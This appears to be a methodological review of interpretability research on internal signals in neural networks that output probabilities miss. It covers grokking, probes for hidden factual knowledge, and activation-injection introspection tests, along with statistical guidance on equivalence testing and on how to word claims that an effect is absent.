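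The 14-billion-parameter result also shows that a large change in a probability need not affect performance on the task. The target for Write was the first word after "User" in an extracted fact. An ablation could make the model write "User is planning a trip" instead of "User plans a trip", which would greatly change the target's probability but preserve the fact. At 4 billion parameters, ablating ten features lowered the probability of the target by 0.695, while the broader ablation in the full system lowered recall only from 83.8% to 79.4%.

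Whether a circuit appears can also depend on the output format. When Mao and colleagues repeated their experiments with a memory system that stores keywords, a summary and tags instead of plain sentences, Qwen3-0.6B did show a sizeable gap for Write. They therefore claim only for the first system that circuits for managing memories appear before circuits for the memories' content. Replacing the transcoders with another version also lowered all three gaps in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, with the gap for Write falling from 0.29 to 0.20.

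The Manage result at 0.6 billion parameters fits the argument about ablation better. Features that were active without any boost raised the probability of the chosen command by about 21 percentage points, so they affected the model's behaviour. The rest of the gap arises because ablating random features increased the probability. However, the model did not always manage its memories well. In one example, it overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking.

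The gap also doesn't prove that the circuit compares the two facts. If a model were always biased towards updating, it would be correct only when updating happened to be right, and the features behind this bias would also produce a causal gap. Mao and colleagues found features associated with particular commands in the 8-billion-parameter model, which makes this explanation less likely at that size. To test it at 0.6 billion parameters, they would need to compare matched cases that call for different commands.

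The size of the gap is also a poor measure of ability. For Manage, it was 0.259 at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.048 at 14 billion. Mao and colleagues think the larger model spreads the computation over more features. The gap could also be smaller if the larger model were nearly certain of its command, because its probability would have little room to fall.

Searching one component at a time can miss a circuit even when the measure is continuous. Gao and Gao ablated each of 288 attention heads in Llama 3.2 3B and found none that changed the margin of the right label by more than 0.12, so a search that kept only heads with an effect above 0.15 would have found nothing. They then used new prompts and ablated together the 24 heads that seemed to suppress the right label most. The margin rose by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

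A head may contribute to a task even if ablating it doesn't lower the margin, because the ablation can have opposing effects. In the same study, ablating the heads that detect repeated labels changed an internal signal in the predicted direction in three model families. The margin on prompts with repeated labels fell as expected in Qwen3-4B, but the effects on the margin in SmolLM3 3B and Llama 3.2 3B did not follow the change in the signal. Gao and Gao attribute this mismatch to other information carried by those heads.

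### A steady score and a changing circuit

After the Pythia models learned agreement, their scores changed little but their circuits kept changing. The 1-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 99.0% and an agreement gap of 3.21 at step 2,000, and 94.8% and 3.48 at the end of training. Yao and colleagues measured the circuit at the subject by ranking neurons and finding the smallest group that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. A group is sufficient to the extent that swapping its activations between the singular and plural versions of a sentence also swaps the model's verb preference.

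| Training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons needed at the subject | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Layer of the most important attention head | 15 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The attention head carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. The most important head changed in six of the ten smaller runs, and none of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training. In one run, a training disturbance replaced all 12 neurons that had met the 50% requirement at step 50,000, but subject-verb agreement did not suffer a comparable setback.

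These circuits affected behaviour throughout, because intervening on them changed the probabilities of the verbs. The average score couldn't show which components were responsible. The reorganisation may also have affected behaviour. At the end of training, the 1-billion-parameter model made errors only on sentences where another noun differed in number from the subject, and Yao and colleagues don't know why it did better at step 2,000. An average over all sentences can stay nearly constant while performance on one kind of sentence gets worse.

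The neuron counts also depend on the 50% requirement. With a requirement of 70%, the number of neurons the 1-billion-parameter model needed rose again at the end of training. Yao and colleagues tested groups whose sizes were powers of two and estimated the values in between, so small differences in the table mean little. The fall from 555 to a few dozen is much too large for this estimation to explain.

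*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a threshold can turn a small change into a jump, as exact match does. It defines a circuit's size as the smallest number of components that can carry an answer from one input to another with a success rate above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 90% and one pair of attention heads succeeds 90.1% of the time, the circuit has two heads. If that pair's success rate falls to 89.9% and no other pair passes, the circuit has at least three.

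Networks with the same accuracy often had circuits of different sizes. Thirty small recurrent networks all solved their task perfectly, but at a threshold of 90%, ten had circuits of two units, nineteen of three and one of four. In one language model, the measured circuit size rose from two heads to three and fell back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed the same.

Results near the threshold also take more trials to confirm. He and colleagues show that the number of interventions needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the best set's success rate and the threshold. A set 1 percentage point above the threshold therefore takes roughly 100 times as many trials as one 10 points above it. A study with too few trials could easily report that a small model has no circuit of a given size when it has one that narrowly passes.

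## Internal progress that output probabilities do not show

A component that raises the probability of the right answer affects the model's behaviour even if the model never writes that answer. In some experiments, however, something inside a network improves steadily while the log-probability of the right answer stays flat, so replacing exact match with log-probability does not reveal the improvement.

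How much such a signal means depends on what the network does with it. A signal is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations. It is used if changing it changes the output. It is cancelled if another component offsets its effect on the output, so that the signal makes little or no difference to the unaltered model's outputs.

Suppose a signal adds 2 to the margin of Canberra over Sydney whenever the question is about the capital, and a later component subtracts 2 in the same cases. Questions about the capital and about the largest city then get the same margin. If the later component works independently of the signal, ablating the signal lowers the margin by 2 and reveals the cancellation. But if the component responds to the signal, ablating the signal removes both effects and the margin doesn't change. In that case, researchers have to ablate the later component, or hold it fixed,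 and check whether the two questions get different margins.

### A circuit behind memorised answers

Some networks fit their training examples early but generalise to new ones only after much more training, a pattern called grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network was learning. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data (epochs), then rose to nearly 100%.

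The finished network treats numbers as positions on a circle and addition as rotation. It represents $a$ and $b$ by sines and cosines at a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, then combines them with trigonometric identities. The logit of each possible answer $c$ is approximately

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer, and the cosines mostly cancel for other answers. The network used five of the 56 possible frequencies. Removing any of the five from the logits sharply increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the finished network uses this circuit.

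Nanda and colleagues calculated two further losses to follow the circuit through training. The restricted loss is calculated with only the five frequencies kept in the logits, while the excluded loss measures how well the network does on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed.

| Epochs | 0 to 1,400 | 1,400 to 9,400 | 9,400 to 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |
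| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |

The rise in excluded loss shows that the network increasingly relied on the circuit for pairs it had previously memorised. The circuit was therefore in use thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped. The fall in restricted loss shows that the circuit could already help with unseen pairs once the rest of the network stopped interfering.

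An invented example shows how large this interference can be. Suppose the circuit adds 5 to the logit of the right answer, and the memorising weights add a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5, to each of the 113 logits. The highest logit among the 112 wrong answers will typically be nearly 13, so the network is usually wrong. The average log-probability of the right answer is about −8, worse than the −4.7 it would have if all answers were equally likely. Yet the right answer still has a higher logit than a randomly chosen wrong one about 76% of the time. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training. If it reduces the standard deviation of the random amounts to 1, the network will nearly always be right, although the circuit hasn't changed.

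Both of Nanda and colleagues' measures come from filtering the network's logits, so the circuit was already affecting the output, and only the usual way of scoring one answer at a time hid it. However, the researchers needed the logits for all the pairs, and they knew which frequencies to keep only because they had analysed the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive progress measures by analysing the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

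### Progress in learning a parity

This kind of plateau can occur without memorisation. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, gave networks random strings of bits, each +1 or −1, and trained them to output the product of a few of the bits, without specifying which ones. With 50 bits, three of them relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets. Someone who knew only two of the three relevant bits would be right exactly half the time, so finding part of the set does not improve accuracy.

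The loss and error of most networks barely moved for a long time, then fell quickly. During the plateau, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew gradually, in a way that distinguished learning from training on noise. None of a million training runs succeeded early, as some would have if training were a random search.

Barak and colleagues also analysed an idealised network that divides the bits into groups, each containing one relevant bit, then computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums together. The table shows the solution to their equations for 300 bits in three groups, with every weight starting at 1. Time is given as a fraction of the time the relevant weights take to reach infinity.

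| Time | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on each relevant bit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Correlation of output with the right answer | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 50.2% | 51.5% | 66% | 94% |

The relevant weights have doubled by halfway, but accuracy is still almost exactly at chance. This resembles the late rise of exact match, which multiplies several steadily improving numbers together. Exact match does this in the scoring, so another metric can undo it, but here the multiplication happens inside the network. Barak's Windows on Theory post describes the parity result as similar to the mirage argument, but the smooth curve here comes from measuring the weights, not from rescoring the answers.

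The relevant weights affect the output throughout, so the model uses the signal, but the signal is too weak for an ordinary test to detect. At the halfway point, an evaluator would need about 130,000 examples for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

### Intervening on the plateau

More recent studies also mostly use small networks and artificial tasks, but they test more directly whether the hidden progress causes the later jump. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add each number in a list to the one before it and give the remainder after division by 17. They supplied new examples at every step, which rules out memorisation. The model's attention to the right numbers rose gradually while the loss hardly moved. Multiplying this attention by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened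 it. Giving a new model the final attention weights and embeddings mostly removed the plateau, but giving it the final feed-forward weights did not.

The plateau was also visible in what the model wrote. It quickly learned the first output, which only required copying, and then tended to repeat the same token. As its attention improved, it repeated tokens less, even though the loss, an average of log-probabilities, was still nearly flat. Gopalani and Hu found that the Pythia and OLMo language models also tended to repeat tokens early in training.

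Two 2026 studies intervened on grokking. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* compared networks with different built-in assumptions about the structure of the task. When the assumptions were correct, the internal representations of unseen examples began to group by answer thousands of epochs before accuracy jumped. None of the 95 runs generalised before its probes showed a change. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* worked out before training which subspace, or set of directions in the network's internal space, the network would move towards. This addresses a major weakness of the earlier progress measures, which depended on the finished network. Supplying the subspace at the start cut the median time to grokking from 64,050 steps to 150.

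A probe can also separate what a network has represented from what its final layer does with it. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31. Over a stretch of training chosen in advance, the training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on 193 unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%. A new output layer, fitted to the network's activations on the training pairs, reached 90% at update 6,500 in every run. The networks' own outputs did not reach 90% until update 9,631 or later. The training rule was unusual in taking steps of fixed length however small the gradient was, so the weights could keep moving while the loss was flat.

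Random guessing would have got about 6 of the 193 pairs right, so an accuracy of zero suggests that the outputs were systematically wrong, which is a trace of what the network had learned. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved that a network can go from zero to perfect accuracy on unseen pairs through cancellation alone. In their construction, one group of units pushes the output towards the right answer throughout, but a second group, active only on unseen pairs, outweighs it until weight decay shrinks the second group. Their proof covers only a specially constructed starting point, and they don't show that ordinary training reaches it.

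The refitted layer sometimes succeeded later than the network's own outputs. In experiments with transformers, it reached 50% accuracy later in all 30 runs. A probe can therefore miss something the network is already using.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on modular addition, sparse parity and a task that combines permutations. Representations improved slowly from the start, while the output layer quickly became tuned to the training examples. In a previously reported case of grokking on handwritten digits, however, unusual training settings had made the representations worse early on, and the delayed improvement was partly a recovery. So a late jump in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a useful circuit was growing beforehand.

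### Facts that a probe ranks better

For language models, the best-known evidence of information missing from the output comes from Gekhman and colleagues. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled ones, and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model marked the answers. A score's measure of knowledge for one question is the share of pairs that it ranks correctly:

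$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

Gekhman and colleagues compared three scores based on output probabilities with an internal score. The first output score was the probability of the answer, the second corrected that probability for length, and the third was the probability of "True" when the model judged a proposed answer. The internal score came from a linear probe, trained on separate questions, that read the model's activations after the model had processed the question and the answer.

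One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. In a sample of six answers, raw probability ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, the "True" score ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

The probe scored higher than all three output scores for every combination of model and subject. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best output score (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B, mainly because Llama's "True" score was better. Much of what is missing from a model's answers can therefore appear in its output when it is prompted to check an answer. The gap between probe and output was also small on Villuri and colleagues' logic test.

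In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the models had not produced it in 1,000 samples. This is possible because the probe only has to score an answer it is given, while sampling has to produce the answer. How often this would happen by chance depends on the number of different wrong answers. A random ranking would put the correct answer first about 1% of the time with 100 wrong answers, and about 9% of the time with ten.

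A more general objection is that the probe was trained on labelled answers and the three output scores were not. To meet Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge, the probe would also have to beat a classifier trained on the same labels using only output probabilities, and three fixed scores are not a substitute for that classifier. The probe might also have learned which kinds of answer tend to be correct. However, its correct training examples were the models' own greedy answers, so training should have made it favour likely answers over ones the model never wrote.

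Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples gave an average accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 22.3% when choosing by probability and 21.2% under greedy decoding. This is strong evidence that the signal can be decoded from the activations, but it does not show whether the model uses or cancels it. Researchers could test this by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's probabilities for the answers change.

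In a similar case from grammar, Wang and colleagues trained a probe to tell ordinary English sentences from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled, then tested it on real grammatical errors. In models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probe generally separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than log-probability did. For Llama 3.1 8B on the Dutch benchmark, however, the probe's AUC was only 0.03 higher than log-probability's, and it chose correctly 7 percentage points less often on matched pairs. The output probabilities therefore reflected much of the grammatical information.

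### A "yes" that fades in the last layers

The clearest candidate for a cancelled signal comes from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 32 billion parameters and so falls outside the small range. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether this model can detect changes to its own activations. While the model processed the first part of a conversation, they added a vector associated with a concept such as cats or death to its middle layers. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The conversation was identical with and without the injection, so any difference had to come from stored activations.

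Without an injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.2%, and with one it was 0.3%. For a standard test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the number of sampled answers needed in each condition is

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 39{,}000$$

where $p_1 = 0.002$ and $p_2 = 0.003$. Since both figures are rounded, the true number could be as low as about 10,000 or far higher. Reading the probabilities directly avoids this cost. It also shows that the output is not completely flat, because the change corresponds to a rise of about 0.4 in the margin of "yes" over "no".

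Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the final output matrix to the activations of earlier layers. Around layers 58 to 62 of 64, the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, far above its level without one. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Those layers may cancel the earlier signal, or they may normally convert activations into a different form, since the logit lens only shows what the output would be if the model stopped early. The researchers did not intervene on the last layers, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

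Macar and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test on another model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. When they ablated directions associated with refusal, the detection rate for injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. This is what one would expect if an opposing component had been cancelling the signal. It is unknown whether the same mechanism operates in Qwen.

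Changing the prompt also made the signal appear in Qwen's output. When the question followed a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, "yes" had a probability of 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. Asking more vaguely whether some concept seemed especially salient worked well even without the document. The information was therefore available to the output, but the answer to the plain question barely reflected it.

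An injection might make the model more likely to say "yes" to anything, so a rise in "yes" doesn't necessarily mean the model detected it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked factual questions as a control, and the probabilities moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. But the model was already almost certain of those answers, so even a large change in the margin would hardly have changed the probabilities. Random vectors of the same size are a better control because the question stays the same. Across 16 prompts, they raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. The activations also contained some information about which of nine concepts had been injected, although the model chose "programming" and "truth" too often.

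Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran the factual control on Llama 3.1 8B and compared logits instead of probabilities. With a strong injection in the first layer, the margin of "YES" rose by 3.19 when they asked about an injection and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The two changes were almost identical across 40 combinations of layer and strength, so the apparent detection was only a general shift towards "YES".

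They then injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked which sentence had changed. A push towards "YES" can't help the model choose a sentence, and they moved the injection through all ten positions to balance out any preference for a particular number. The model chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, though only for injections in early layers. It may simply have paid more attention to the altered sentence, without monitoring its own state in any richer sense. Even so, the signal affected its answers, which the yes–no question had been unable to show.

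## What to measure before saying a signal has no behavioural counterpart

In many of these studies, researchers measured the internal signal with a sensitive method and the behaviour with a coarse one. A gap between the two can then appear even if they carry the same information. Psychologists who study unconscious perception have argued over this problem for decades, and their solution also works for language models.

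### Clear averages and poor guesses

In 2014, ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney reported that people detect liars better unconsciously than consciously. Participants watched videos of suspects who were lying or telling the truth. When asked which suspects were lying, they were right 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. They then sorted words such as "honest" and "deceitful" into categories, after seeing a picture of a suspect too briefly to notice it before each word. They responded faster when the word fitted the suspect, so the pictures seemed to have affected them.

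Franz and von Luxburg (2014) reanalysed the data in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*. The difference in reaction time was statistically significant (p = 0.03) but averaged only 4.4 milliseconds, while each person's reaction times varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 146.5 milliseconds. When Franz and von Luxburg used the reaction time on each trial to guess whether the word fitted the suspect, they were right 50.6% of the time. Even the best cut-off for each participant, chosen after the fact, gave only 54%.

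Suppose that two conditions differ by $\delta$ on average, that single trials vary around each average in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that each condition has $n$ independent trials. Then

$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

where $z$ is the difference divided by its standard error. The AUC and the best accuracy depend only on the separation, $\delta/\sigma$, as they did for the logic test. With enough trials, any difference above zero therefore becomes significant, but guesses about a single trial get no better. In the lie-detection study, $\delta/\sigma$ was 0.03, which gives a best accuracy of 50.6%.

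Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, illustrate the mistake with the weights of newborn babies. Boys weigh slightly more than girls, so someone who knows only a baby's weight can guess its sex correctly about 55% of the time. The average weights of 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys still differ very clearly. An experimenter comparing these results might wrongly conclude that people knew more than their guesses revealed, although both results come from the same weights.

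Meyen and colleagues repeated an influential experiment on numbers that participants could barely see. The separation was 0.26 for direct answers and 0.25 for reaction times, the indirect measure, so the indirect measure had no advantage. They also reanalysed 15 well-known studies that had claimed such an advantage in 44 comparisons. They could confirm it in only 8, even though their analytical choices favoured the claim. Most of the other comparisons were inconclusive, so the advantage may still exist in some of them.

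Averaging a feature's activation over thousands of prompts can reveal a small difference that a single greedy answer would not show. A probe's AUC avoids the averaging because it measures how well the activations distinguish individual items. But comparing the AUC with greedy answers still makes the output look worse than it is, because a yes or no discards the size of the margin between the two answers.

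### Scoring the signal and the output alike

A fair comparison starts by defining the behaviour as an expected difference in output between two sets of matched prompts. For the planned-article test, this could be the margin of "an" over "a" before "accountant" minus the same margin before "therapist". Stating the difference in advance stops researchers from treating any difference they find in the output as the signal's behavioural counterpart.

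The next step is to score the internal signal and the output on the same items and in the same unit. Villuri and colleagues did this with their logic test. At 0.6 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the output's, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.096. Testing this difference directly is better than testing each score against chance, because one score can be significant and the other not, even when the two are nearly equal. The separation was 1.72 for the margin and 2.28 for the best probe direction, so the output retained about three-quarters of the probe direction's separation.

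The probe and the behavioural margin should be scored with the same metric on the same kind of comparison. A probe's accuracy on matched pairs shouldn't be compared with a margin's AUC over all items, because matched pairs are easier to rank. Accuracy and AUC also differ numerically. If the two classes are the same size and their scores are normally distributed with equal variance, 75% accuracy at the best threshold corresponds to an AUC of 0.83.

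Selecting items by their output score creates a gap between the signal and the behaviour. Some psychologists excluded participants who did well on the direct task, which lowered the direct score partly by selecting people who had been unlucky. Language-model researchers do something similar when they test a probe only on questions the model got wrong. Villuri and colleagues report that a probe gave the correct verdict on 63.4% of the 82 trials that Qwen3-4B answered incorrectly. The model's accuracy on those trials is 0% by definition, so the comparison exaggerates the probe's advantage. Over all 1,200 trials, the probe scored 95.0% and the model 93.2%, because the probe was right on about 52 trials that the model got wrong and wrong on about 30 that the model got right.

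The output score should also cover every reasonable wording of the answer. Suppose a signal raises the probability of "yes" from 0.06 to 0.10 and leaves "Yes" at 0.02. A researcher who scores only "Yes" will find no effect, but the total has risen from 0.08 to 0.12. This raises the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, by 0.45. The log-odds equal the margin when the model has only two possible answers. Researchers need to add the probabilities of the different wordings before taking the logarithm. They should also avoid counting a string twice, since the probability that an answer begins with "Canberra" already includes the probability of "Canberra, of course".

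### Controls for both measurements

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used an unusually full set of controls. Ferrara altered the activations of eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether their computation had changed. In the two models tested most, the yes–no reports had an AUC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance, over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs. Probes on those two models detected the alteration with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy.

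Ferrara shuffled the labels and retrained the probe 200 times for each model to find out how well it could do by luck. With only 48 held-out cases, 5% of these probes scored 62.5% or more, so a result of 60% would have been no evidence of a signal.

Ferrara also compared the intended alterations with random ones, because a model may react to any disturbance. Llama 3.1 8B reported a change in 71% of cases after a random perturbation and in 50% after the intended one. Ferrara argues that the two should be matched by their effect on the output, since a random change of the same size in the activations usually has less effect. He achieved this for only one model. For another, the random perturbation had about 40% more effect on the output, and for the other six he matched only the size.

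A positive control tests whether the procedure can detect a behavioural counterpart when one exists. Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5 7B to report alterations, and the copy classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs correctly. The original model always answered that nothing had changed. The copy's results show that the procedure could have registered a report of an alteration if the original model had given one.

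Ferrara concludes that the information is lost between the internal state and the verbal report. His evidence doesn't show where the loss occurs, because he scored the models' written answers and not the probabilities of yes and no. A model that always gives the same answer may still have a margin between yes and no that changes with the signal, as Qwen3-0.6B did on the logic test. The signal also had a counterpart in the text Qwen2.5 7B wrote. Its stated confidence in its answer averaged 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 without one, and this confidence had an AUC of 0.647. Ferrara reports this and limits his negative result to the yes–no answers.

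### How small is negligible

*Making 'null effects' informative*, a guide to statistical methods, points out that no experiment can show that a shift is exactly zero. A theory by He and colleagues about what interventions can certify leads to the same conclusion. They show that a finite experiment can establish a claim only if the system is measurably different from every system for which the claim is false. A model with no shift is arbitrarily close to models with a tiny one, so the claim of no shift can't meet this condition, though a claim that the shift is smaller than 0.3 can.

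Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the bound for a negligible effect on the smallest effect of interest. Medicine sometimes has a natural bound. For example, patients with back pain begin to say they feel slightly better when their pain rating falls by about 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. Language models have no such standard, so researchers have to choose a bound that suits the purpose of their study. A log-odds shift of 0.3 raises an answer's probability from 1.0% to 1.35%, or from 50% to 57%. The first change might matter for a harmful answer that a system could give millions of times, and the second for a close choice between two options.

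Another option is to compare the bound with the internal signal. A probe with an AUC of 0.70 has a separation of about 0.74 standard deviations. If the margin has a standard deviation of 2, a shift of 0.3 is a separation of 0.15, so the output could still carry up to about a fifth of the probe's separation. Whether that is negligible is a matter of judgment, and reporting the ratio lets readers see that judgment.

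A replication can take its bound from the original study. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a study of electrical brain stimulation, used the effect size that the original experiment had a 33% chance of detecting. Ruling out effects of that size shows that the original experiment was too small to be convincing. However, a very small original study gives a very loose bound, so this method is better for judging old evidence than for claiming that an effect is absent.

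Once researchers have set a bound, they can test equivalence with two one-sided tests, one to rule out shifts of +0.3 or more and one to rule out shifts of −0.3 or less. If each test has a 5% error rate, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% on each side, lies entirely between the bounds. A result that does not differ significantly from zero is not enough to show equivalence, because any small enough study will produce one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines whether compressed models match their originals, committed in advance not to treat such a result as equivalence.

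Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, advise researchers to decide what effect is too small to matter before seeing the data. Ferrara instead calculated the tightest bound his data would support, and found that any advantage over chance was below 0.15 percentage points of AUC. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls bounds of this kind "exclusion bounds". They rule out larger effects, but they don't establish that the remaining ones are negligible, because nobody decided beforehand what would count as negligible.

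A narrow interval also covers only sampling uncertainty. Ferrara left out pairs in which a model's report was unreadable, and got a separation of 0.004. When he counted unreadable reports as showing no evidence of detection, the separation became −0.122. He rightly concludes that neither figure is evidence of detection, but his tight bound applies to only one way of scoring the reports.

### An example with 400 items

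Suppose that a model chooses between two answers and that a researcher measures the margin of the less likely one. She has 400 items with the signal and 400 without it, and the margins have a standard deviation of 2 in each condition. The standard error of the difference is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{400}} \approx 0.14$$

If the average margin is 0.4 higher with the signal, $z$ is about 2.8, which is clearly significant. On a typical item, the answer's probability rises from 1.0% to about 1.5%, and the top answer stays the same. The AUC is only about 0.56, so it is hard to tell from the margin on a single item whether the signal was present. The signal still has a weak behavioural counterpart.

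The researcher would almost certainly miss the signal's effect if she compared only greedy answers. If the margins follow bell curves, the less likely answer would be the greedy answer in about 4 of the 400 items without the signal and 7 with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, she would need about 4,300 items in each condition. If she compared the margins instead, she would need about 390.

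Now suppose the difference is only 0.02, with a 90% interval from about −0.21 to 0.25. The interval lies within ±0.3, so the result is evidence against an average shift of 0.3 or more in either direction. The table adds two results with different numbers of items.

| Items per condition | Observed shift | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero | Equivalent within ±0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
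| 400 | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.63 | Yes | No |
| 400 | 0.02 | −0.21 to 0.25 | No | Yes |
| 100 | 0.02 | −0.45 to 0.49 | No | No |
| 40,000 | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 | Yes | Yes |

A shift of 0.02 measured on 100 items is not enough evidence to say whether an effect is present or absent. With 40,000 items, a shift can be real but still too small to matter by the researcher's own standard.

She was rather lucky to get a clear result with 400 items. Even if the true shift were zero, the equivalence test would succeed only about 37% of the time at this size, and she would need about 760 items in each condition to raise that to 80%. Matched pairs can considerably reduce the number of items needed. If the margins within a pair had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error for 400 pairs would fall from 0.14 to 0.06, and the test would almost always succeed when the true shift is zero.

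These calculations treat the items as independent, but prompts made from a few templates are not independent. Suppose the 400 items in each condition came from 20 templates, with different templates in the two conditions and a correlation of 0.1 between items from the same template. Each condition would then provide as much information as about 138 independent items. The shift of 0.4 would no longer be significant, and the interval around 0.02 would extend from −0.38 to 0.42, which is too wide to support a claim of absence. Villuri and colleagues accounted for this dependence by resampling whole patterns of deduction instead of single trials.

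An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. If a signal raises the margin by 1 on half the items and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average shift is zero and the equivalence test will succeed with enough data. Researchers who suspect this should name the groups in advance and test each separately.

### Other training runs and interventions

A result from one model may not apply to another trained in the same way, since runs that differ only in their random seed can fall into separate clusters. Psychologists have the same problem with individual people. In *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026) tested six participants over thousands of trials each and analysed each participant separately. In three of the six, a hidden arrow affected reaction times more than it affected direct answers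 about its direction, at least when the arrow appeared very shortly before the next image. An average over all six would not have shown that the participants differed.

It is also more informative to test equivalence in each training run and report how many pass than to pool items across runs. Five runs with 400 items each do not provide the same evidence as 2,000 items from one model, because the claim is about models as well as items. If only one trained model exists, as with most large language models, the claim should name that model and be limited to it.

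The final step is to ablate the signal on the items where the behaviour seems absent and score the effect by the margin, because a later component may be cancelling the signal. If the ablation seems to have no effect, that result also needs an equivalence test and a comparison with random ablations that disturb the output about as much.

### Wordings that the evidence allows

The phrase "no behavioural counterpart" suggests that researchers have searched every possible output. What they have measured usually supports a more limited statement.

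| Wording | What the researcher must have done | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| "Not emitted under greedy decoding" | Generated one greedy answer per item | The probabilities may differ greatly between conditions |
| "Not emitted in *n* samples" | Sampled repeatedly with stated settings | The model may produce the answer at a rate up to about 3/*n* |
| "No shift detected in the margin" | Compared matched prompts and found no significant difference | Any shift inside the confidence interval |
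| "Average shifts of *x* or more ruled out" | Calculated the bound from the data | Smaller shifts, which may matter |
| "No average shift larger than the stated bound" | Fixed the bound in advance and passed an equivalence test | Smaller shifts, opposite shifts that cancel, and effects with other prompts |

The last wording can also cover several training runs or an ablation if each passed its own test, but it should still include the contrast, the scored answers and the prompt. Claims about a model in general would need many more contrasts.

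Some interfaces return text but no probabilities, which is a problem for outsiders who want to check a developer's claim about a model they can use only through such an interface. This should rarely be a problem for the researchers who found the signal, because anyone who can read a model's activations can also compute its logits.

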